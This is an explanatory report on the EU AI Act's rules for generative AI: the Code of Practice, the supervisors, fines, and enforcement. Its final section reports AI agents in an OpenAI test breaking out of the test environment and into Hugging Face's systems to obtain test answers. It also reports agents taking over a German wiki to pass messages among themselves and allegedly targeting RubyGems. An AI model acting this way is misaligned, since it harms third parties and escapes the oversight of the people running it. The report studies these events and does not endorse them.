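# The EU AI Act's rules for generative AI and their enforcement against rogue actors

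## What the AI Act covers and who enforces it

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have begun to apply in stages. It directly binds companies and people in all 27 member states, but each state must appoint its own supervisors and set its own penalty rules. The Act covers uses of AI as different as CV-sorting software and police face recognition, and several of its rules concern generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed some duties and added a new ban.

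The Act works much like European product-safety law. A company has to meet requirements before it supplies a product, and public authorities then check what is on the market and can fine the company or order the product's withdrawal. This works much better against businesses that authorities can identify and locate, and that have revenue to lose, than against a fraudster with a chatbot account or the anonymous owner of a website that makes fake nudes. Stopping such people also requires criminal law, rules for online platforms and help from private firms.

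### Models and systems, providers and deployers

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the working product around it, with an interface, filters and other parts its users need. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and OpenAI's GPT models are the models inside it. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke).

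The Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose ones, which can do many different tasks and fit into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

Responsibility depends on this distinction because different companies can run thousands of systems that use the same model. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Someone who builds a website around a downloaded image model and offers it to the public is the provider of a new system, even though another company trained the model. A deployer uses a system under their own authority, as a bank does when it runs a chatbot for its customers. One company can be both provider and deployer.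 When staff use a system under their employer's procedures, the employer is the deployer, according to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued in February 2025.

On paper, the Act applies to any provider that supplies the EU market, wherever it is based, and to providers and deployers outside the EU when people use their system's output in the EU.

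### The risk levels and the place of generative AI

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level consists of nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as those used for exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, are legal but must meet strict requirements. The third level, which includes ordinary chatbots, carries only transparency duties. The fourth covers the many remaining systems, for which the Act has almost no specific rules.

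The Act's rules for generative AI are spread across the text rather than grouped under a separate risk level. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and meet other duties, whatever products the models are used in. If a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm such as damage to public security or democratic processes, its provider must also evaluate the model and assess the risks. A model falls into this class when it reaches a defined level of capability or the Commission designates it.

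Transparency duties apply to AI systems, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes separate duties for providers and deployers. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with a machine and mark synthetic output so that software can recognise it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

The bans also apply to generative tools. A chatbot that uses deceptive techniques to push people into seriously harmful decisions can fall under the ban on harmful manipulation, and the newest ban covers tools that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The high-risk rules matter less for generative AI, because a language model falls under them mainly when someone builds it into a listed use such as recruitment.

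The Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from some of its rules, but the bans, the transparency duties and the high-risk rules still apply to them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. 高 reports that breaches of the transparency duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

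### Who supervises whom

Only the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities check AI systems once they are on the market, and they can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.

The AI Omnibus moved some supervision of AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office is now the only supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, developed, and of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some uses even if the provider built the model, including critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products such as medical devices. They also supervise most deployers, so if a bank uses OpenAI's chatbot, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national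 authority supervises the bank.

The operator of a small nudification app, which turns a photo of a real person into a fake nude, has probably not trained a general-purpose model, so under this division the case belongs to a national authority. Member states have been slow to set up these authorities. They had until 2 August 2025 to name them, but Marcelin found only eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. That list may understate what governments had done, and the count is now nine months old. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark still had no national supervisor.

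The AI Office's capacity is limited too. Days before it gained its enforcement powers over model providers, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget. A national authority that suspects a company under the Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office then has up to four months to state whether it will act.

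A separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, covers the online services where AI output spreads. It sets out how online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries must deal with illegal content. The largest platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The Commission supervises how they do this, while national authorities supervise most smaller services.

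The AI Act and the DSA overlap when a platform has an AI system built into it. A recital of the AI Omnibus (an explanatory paragraph in its preamble) makes the platform's DSA risk assessments and audits the starting point, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Under the same recital, investigators may use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which could slow them down.

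### When the rules apply

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the two implementation steps for 2025. The AI Omnibus set most of the later dates. *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, by the law firm Kennedys, adds the 2027 deadline for older models.

| Date | What applies from then | Effect of the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training in AI ("AI literacy") and the first eight bans | A softer training duty |
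| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; deadline for states to name authorities and set penalties | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the AI Office's enforcement powers over model providers | Four more months for the marking of output from systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on tools for non-consensual intimate images and CSAM; end of the extra time for marking | Both are new |
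| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Delay from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Delay from 2 August 2027 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the national authorities and the technical standards that companies would use to comply were behind schedule. The delay matters little for malicious use of generative AI, because the rules most relevant to it now apply, apart from the extra time for older models. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that national authorities have been able to enforce the original bans since August 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the new ban starts on 2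 December 2026.

### Three kinds of rogue actor

Rogue actors are people or organisations that knowingly break these rules or use generative AI to harm others. A rogue AI agent, meaning one that acts outside its instructions, is a separate problem. It helps to sort rogue actors by how they get the technology and whether anyone knows who they are, since these largely determine who can stop them.

Some rogue actors are criminals who use a lawful service. They open or steal an account with a mainstream chatbot or image generator, then work around its safeguards. The company that runs the service may have met every legal duty. It is likely to notice the abuse before anyone else, and it holds the account records that police would need.

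An anonymous operator of a tool with an unlawful purpose, such as a nudification app, is a provider under the Act and risks the highest fines. An authority cannot collect a fine from someone it cannot identify, but it can often find the intermediaries the operator depends on, such as app stores, hosts, domain registrars and payment companies.

Some companies that do not comply are known to regulators. A firm might refuse to hand over documents about its model, or release an image generator without adequate safeguards. Regulators can contact such a company, but whether this has any effect depends on the evidence, the regulator's resolve and how much business the company has in the EU.

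The new ban in the AI Omnibus addresses each of these situations. The recital on its scope deals separately with systems intended to make the prohibited material, systems that foreseeably produce it because they lack reasonable safeguards, and users who misuse lawful systems or circumvent their protections. Real cases can combine these, for instance when a hidden operator secretly runs an app on a reputable company's model.

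### Suppliers first, and the gap for personal use

The Act focuses on suppliers partly because it rests mostly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so it applies mainly when someone supplies a product. The European Commission's guidelines call this a "market-based logic" and use it to explain why research before release is exempt. The focus is also practical, because a provider can add a safeguard once and change what every user can do, whereas an authority that pursued users would have to find them one at a time. Under the guidelines, providers are therefore expected to build in protection against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate, and deployers are expected not to bypass it.

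Many individual users are not deployers, because the Act's definition leaves out anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. Article 2(10) repeats the exclusion for people whose use is "purely personal". A homeowner who puts face recognition on the front door has no duties under the Act, but the company that supplied the system still has all of its duties. Regular economic gain makes an activity professional, so the exclusion does not cover a person who sells fake nudes week after week.

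It is less clear whether the Act applies to someone who makes such an image out of spite or for amusement. Under the European Commission's guidelines, criminal activity is never purely personal, even without profit, so the exclusion does not protect it. But the exclusion still covers other unlawful conduct, such as breaches of data protection law. On this reading, the Act applies to a private individual only where criminal law already does. If a member state punishes the sharing of fake nudes but not their creation, a person who makes one and shows nobody may be outside both the Act and criminal law. The guidelines are non-binding and predate the new ban, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

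PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*, a legal commentary, observed that Article 5, which contains the bans, did not use the terms "provider" and "deployer", and argued that it extends to anyone who puts a prohibited system on the market. The new ban is more specific about the use of tools that make intimate images or CSAM. According to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), such use breaches the ban only where "the deployer" acts for that purpose, which brings back the personal-use exclusion.

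Even under a broad reading of the Act, police and prosecutors would do most of the enforcement against rogue actors. The Act does not create offences of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail or hacking, and market surveillance authorities' usual tools are poorly suited to tracing anonymous individuals. Under the AI Omnibus, member states may prosecute conduct that breaches the new ban if it is also a crime, provided that they do not punish the same person twice for the same act.

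## The duties of model providers and the Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model providers in broad terms. Providers of the most capable models must, for instance, ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and companies could reasonably disagree about what that means. The Act therefore allows for codes of practice that turn the duties into concrete steps. The one for models, the General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice, is voluntary. Many of the large American and European developers have signed it, but Meta has refused, and xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, has accepted only one of its three chapters.

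The Code is a good first test of what the Act can achieve with a company that regulators can easily reach but that would rather not cooperate.

### Duties for every model provider

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of late July 2026, sets out four main duties that apply regardless of a model's capabilities.

Providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation covering how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists other required contents, such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, number of parameters and methods of distribution. Providers do not have to publish the documentation, but they must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. If criminals later misuse the model, the documentation could help investigators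 establish which weaknesses the provider already knew about.

Providers must also give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. A firm building a homework helper, for example, needs to know how reliably the model refuses sexual requests. Providers may still protect their trade secrets.

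The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law generally lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the copyright holder has opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The policy must include a way to detect and respect these opt-outs. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025), another law firm's guide, describes the aim as protecting copyright holders while giving developers a clear legal framework for using large datasets.

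Finally, providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a template from the AI Office. They must name the main public and private datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, which PYMNTS describes as the top 10% of domain names by amount of data collected. The European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that this duty also covers open-source models, whose providers are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, it will not check whether the company used a particular book or photograph, so copyright holders still have to prove their claims in national courts.

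None of the duties in Article 53 requires a provider to make its model harder to misuse. A company could record that its model readily writes convincing scam emails, hand over the file when the AI Office asks, and still comply. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risk, but it covers only models with systemic risk.

### The compute threshold

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a figure a hundred times lower, 10^23, as an indication that a model is general-purpose at all.

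A common approximation makes it possible to estimate the training compute of a language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words that the model learns from. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

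6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

A total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is 90% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. If the developer trained the same model on 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption would apply. Under recital 111 of the Act, the total also includes the computation a developer uses to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating synthetic training data. A developer that had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore exceed the threshold if it used a little over 10^24 more on such work.

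The threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, which is only loosely related to how much harm the model could do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capabilities from less compute. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, would need only about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when developments like these make it out of date.

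The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of experts who advise the AI Office and must be independent of AI providers. The Commission lists evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools among the criteria. If tests showed that the 100-billion-parameter model described above could break into computer networks as well as the leading models can, the Commission would have grounds to designate it.

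A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk. It must show that the model's capabilities do not create such a risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

A specialised image generator can produce convincing fake nudes with far less training than a leading language model needs, so the models behind many nudification apps probably fall well below the threshold. Their developers would then have no duties under Article 55, and regulators would have to rely on the rules for AI systems.

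### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Providers of models above the line, or of models that the Commission has designated, have four more duties. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which reproduces the legal text, they must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from the model's development, release or use
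- record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The duty to reduce systemic risks covers misuse only when the risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale and is significant for the EU market. The risk of a model letting thousands of unskilled people carry out ransomware attacks (which lock a victim's files until the victim pays) would probably meet these conditions, while one fraudster's use of a chatbot to deceive a pensioner would not.

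In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Code's reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### What the Code asks signatories to do about misuse

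Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. Two of its chapters cover Article 53. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model's licence, technical specifications, uses and datasets, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The copyright chapter commits signatories to keep a copyright policy, scrape only works they can lawfully access, and respect notices that reserve rights. They must also take steps against infringing output and give copyright holders a way to complain, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

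The longest chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), covers Article 55. Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Sexual deepfakes and CSAM are not among the four, so a signatory must address them under this chapter only if it finds that they are a systemic risk of its model.

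A company about to release a model with strong programming skills, for example, first writes scenarios of how the model could cause large-scale harm, such as a criminal group using it to attack hospitals. It then gathers evidence from past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews, and tests the model. The tests suggested in the chapter include human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. For weapons, where the relevant knowledge may be classified, testers can use a safer substitute task.

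The company uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must set the criteria for this decision beforehand in a written framework. The criteria are usually measurable levels of capability, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may get around its safeguards.

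If the risk is too high, the company cannot proceed as planned. It can hold the model back, restrict access or add safeguards, and it must then repeat the assessment. Possible safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users at first. Safeguards must withstand deliberate attack, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and further training that removes its refusals. The company must also consider how it distributes the model. Filters on its own servers may be enough for a chatbot, but they don't protect a model that people can download and run themselves.

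After release, signatories must monitor how people use the model, for instance by watching public forums and known malware. They must also give suitable outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

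By the time a company releases a model, it must normally give the AI Office a report that justifies releasing it, describes the safeguards and their limits, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. The company must update the report if new evidence seriously undermines that justification. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months unless little has changed.

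Signatories must also protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, because a thief who runs a stolen copy can ignore account bans and filters. The Code waives this commitment for any model less capable than one that anyone can already download, since criminals would gain little by stealing it. As open-weight models improve, more models will qualify for the waiver, but their providers will still have the cybersecurity duty in Article 55.

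The chapter lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, although the company must justify its decision to the AI Office. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about similar models. It mentions vetting users and monitoring what they type only as examples of safeguards. The commitments do not require companies to verify customers' identities or to warn competitors about someone whose account they have closed for attempted hacking, so a person banned by one company can try another.

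### Who has signed and who has refused

Signing the Code mainly makes it easier to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance in other ways. Its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls this "streamlined compliance". Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) adds that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail. Signing does not guarantee that a company will pass an inspection, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only formal European standards will create a legal presumption that a provider complies, and only for the duties they cover.

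By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the German image-model maker Black Forest Labs. Some say their existing practices fit the Code well. In July 2026, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code, as Daws reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026).

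xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. In July 2025 the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code of Practice. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced the decision and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, and warned that the rules would hold back advanced AI in Europe. The aircraft maker Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code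 of conduct*. A Commission spokesperson replied to Meta that the Code was voluntary but "a solid benchmark", and that companies taking another route risked more scrutiny.

Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention six-monthly reports, random test samples or a 30-day limit on delaying outside research. But the article is so general that any practical code would have to add detail, and a company that objects to a particular step can decline to sign and defend its own method. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) reports that Meta signed the separate voluntary transparency code on labelling AI-generated content in July 2026, so the company does not reject voluntary codes in general.

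The large Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are not listed as signatories either. We can infer little about their reasons from this, since a company can stay out of the Code without announcing a decision.

### What still binds a company that does not sign

The legal duties apply whether or not a provider signs the Code. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta therefore still has to document its models and publish training summaries, and it must evaluate any of its models with systemic risk and report incidents involving them. By refusing to sign, Meta keeps more freedom over how it does these things but gives up a ready-made way to satisfy the regulator. The Code also puts some pressure on non-signatories,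 because the AI Office can ask why their methods are as good as the ones their competitors follow.

The public training summaries are the best evidence so far of how much signing the Code matters, because anyone can check whether a company has published its summary. Early results were poor. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three companies that had signed the Code and then released new models without meaningful summaries. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no summaries from OpenAI or Google, which had both signed, or from xAI.

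Compliance had improved by August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin AI accountability lab AIAL, covers 39 summaries, including ones from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The lab judged that about 20 more were missing, not counting older models whose providers have until August 2027. Most summaries received a C for transparency, and no provider had named the specific websites it scraped, although the template asks for them. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing CSAM from the training data, though the template has a section on illegal content.

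OpenAI and Google had promised to follow the Code and xAI had rejected the relevant chapters, yet all three published summaries only after the first checks had found none. This suggests that approaching enforcement mattered more than signing the Code. The evidence is limited because companies also had more time to prepare and more new models to document, and because the grades reflect the researchers' own reading of what the law requires. The summaries also show little about whether signatories follow the safety chapter, since most evidence of this goes to the AI Office and stays confidential.

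In August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Only 22 companies had signed any part of the Code by September, so some recipients must not have signed it. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, and can use its formal powers if these fail.

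Such scrutiny is likely to work on Meta, which has a large European business and has said it objects to the Code. It may work less well on a provider that ignores the duties altogether. AIAL found a training summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although several others had recently released prominent models.

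## The AI Office's first information requests and the Hugging Face breach

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have finished preparing. On this reading, they should know whether their models pose systemic risk, have their documents ready, and have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

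A month earlier, AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The breach has become the first real test of the Office's powers, partly because it is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models.

### What the Office asked

Most recipients had to answer questions about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Office approached more than 30 companies about this. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

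Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models also received questions about safety. The Office asked how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by a person or an AI. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use once the public can access it. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

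The question about monitoring bears most directly on criminals who use lawful services. A company that does not watch for misuse is unlikely to notice a fraud ring running scams through its chatbot, and the AI Office cannot see the company's user accounts. But even a full answer would only describe the company's methods, and the company and the police would still have to identify the fraudsters.

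The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but Virkkunen declined to identify any company to Euractiv. She said the safety questions had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. A request is therefore weak evidence that the Office suspects its recipient of wrongdoing, and a company that received none may have answered the questions earlier.

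### From a request to a withdrawal order

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has a series of powers over model providers, each more intrusive than the last. Christoph sets them out as follows.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | At any time, from any provider of a general-purpose model |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it and to its source code | When the information is insufficient, or after an alert about systemic risk from the scientific panel |
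| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When it finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Impose a fine | When a provider breaks its duties or obstructs the steps above |

Suppose a company tells the Office its chatbot refuses almost every request for help with ransomware. The Office can demand the test results under Article 91. If the tests covered only English requests, it can obtain access to the model under Article 92 and have independent experts repeat them in other languages. If the chatbot helps with ransomware in those languages, the Office can require better safeguards under Article 93. In an extreme case, it can order the company to take the model off the EU market.

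Before demanding access or corrective measures, the Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the company explains its tests and safeguards. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where firms often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law. Settlements could produce fixes quickly, but if the Office accepted vague promises, other companies would see that it wants to avoid a confrontation.

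The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts. It also lets a company see the case file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine. These safeguards take time. Christoph points out that the Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

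### How large a fine can be

Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of (3% × worldwide annual turnover) and €15 million

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is 3%, or €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the cap is €15 million. That is also 3% of a turnover of €500 million. Below that turnover, the cap is more than 3%, and the percentage rises as turnover falls. It is 15% for the company with €100 million, which could hurt far more than 3% would hurt a large competitor.

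These are ceilings, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The percentage is lower than the 6% maximum in the Digital Services Act and the 4% in the EU's data protection law. Even so, Christoph calculates that the cap for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

A provider also risks a fine if it refuses a request for information, gives incomplete or misleading answers, denies access to a model or ignores a corrective measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* places incomplete information under the 3% cap, which matches the wording of Article 101. Christoph gives a lower cap, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but those figures appear in Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities.

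Obstruction needs its own penalty because the provider holds most of the evidence about its model. If the Commission could fine only unsafe conduct, a company with damaging test results would do best to withhold them, since the Office might never prove the underlying breach. With the same cap on fines for both offences, the company gains much less by hiding the results. Obstruction is also easier to prove, because the Office needs to show only that an answer was missing or false, not how dangerous the model is.

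The Office seems willing to give companies a second chance. Euractiv reports that the Commission can issue a second request if a company does not answer the first, and that the company risks a fine if it does not answer the second.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models when AI agents running on them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies one model as GPT-5.6 Sol and describes the other as more powerful and unreleased. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking requests to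 measure what the models could do.

Nobody appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the case concerns rogue AI agents rather than a rogue actor. It still shows how the Office would handle a serious failure at a known company. OpenAI should be one of the easier companies to supervise, since it has signed the whole Code of Practice and has a large business in Europe.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained publicly that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. 高 reports that he used the episode to urge the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence" after the attack (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

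OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, as both Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) state. Benifei's complaint would still make sense if the notification came after the blog post, or if the Office did not tell Parliament about it.

### What a company must report, and how quickly

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not translate "undue delay" into days, but the Code of Practice does so for its signatories:

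- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The five-day deadline most obviously applies to the Hugging Face breach. The two public announcements were five days apart, but OpenAI may have known of its models' involvement before announcing it, so the gap does not show whether the company met the deadline.

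It is harder to decide which events count as serious. The legal definition depends mostly on harm that has already occurred, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that later incidents may not be.

Two other incidents at OpenAI illustrate the difficulty. In the spring of 2026, the company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so the Code set no obvious deadline. Independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation that they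 had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on RubyGems.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, drawing on Reuters, wrote in September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving an incident report about it. Later that month, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Both outlets appear to rely on the same remarks by Regnier, who warned companies that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported only the most serious of the three incidents, which would support Euractiv's suggestion that the company interprets its reporting duty narrowly.

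The Code gives companies some reason to report doubtful cases. It states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission takes the same position on its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the Code, signatories should also consider "near misses" when they reassess risks. Hennis (2026) observes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act itself never mentions them. A company can therefore have to study an event internally without having to report it to the Office.

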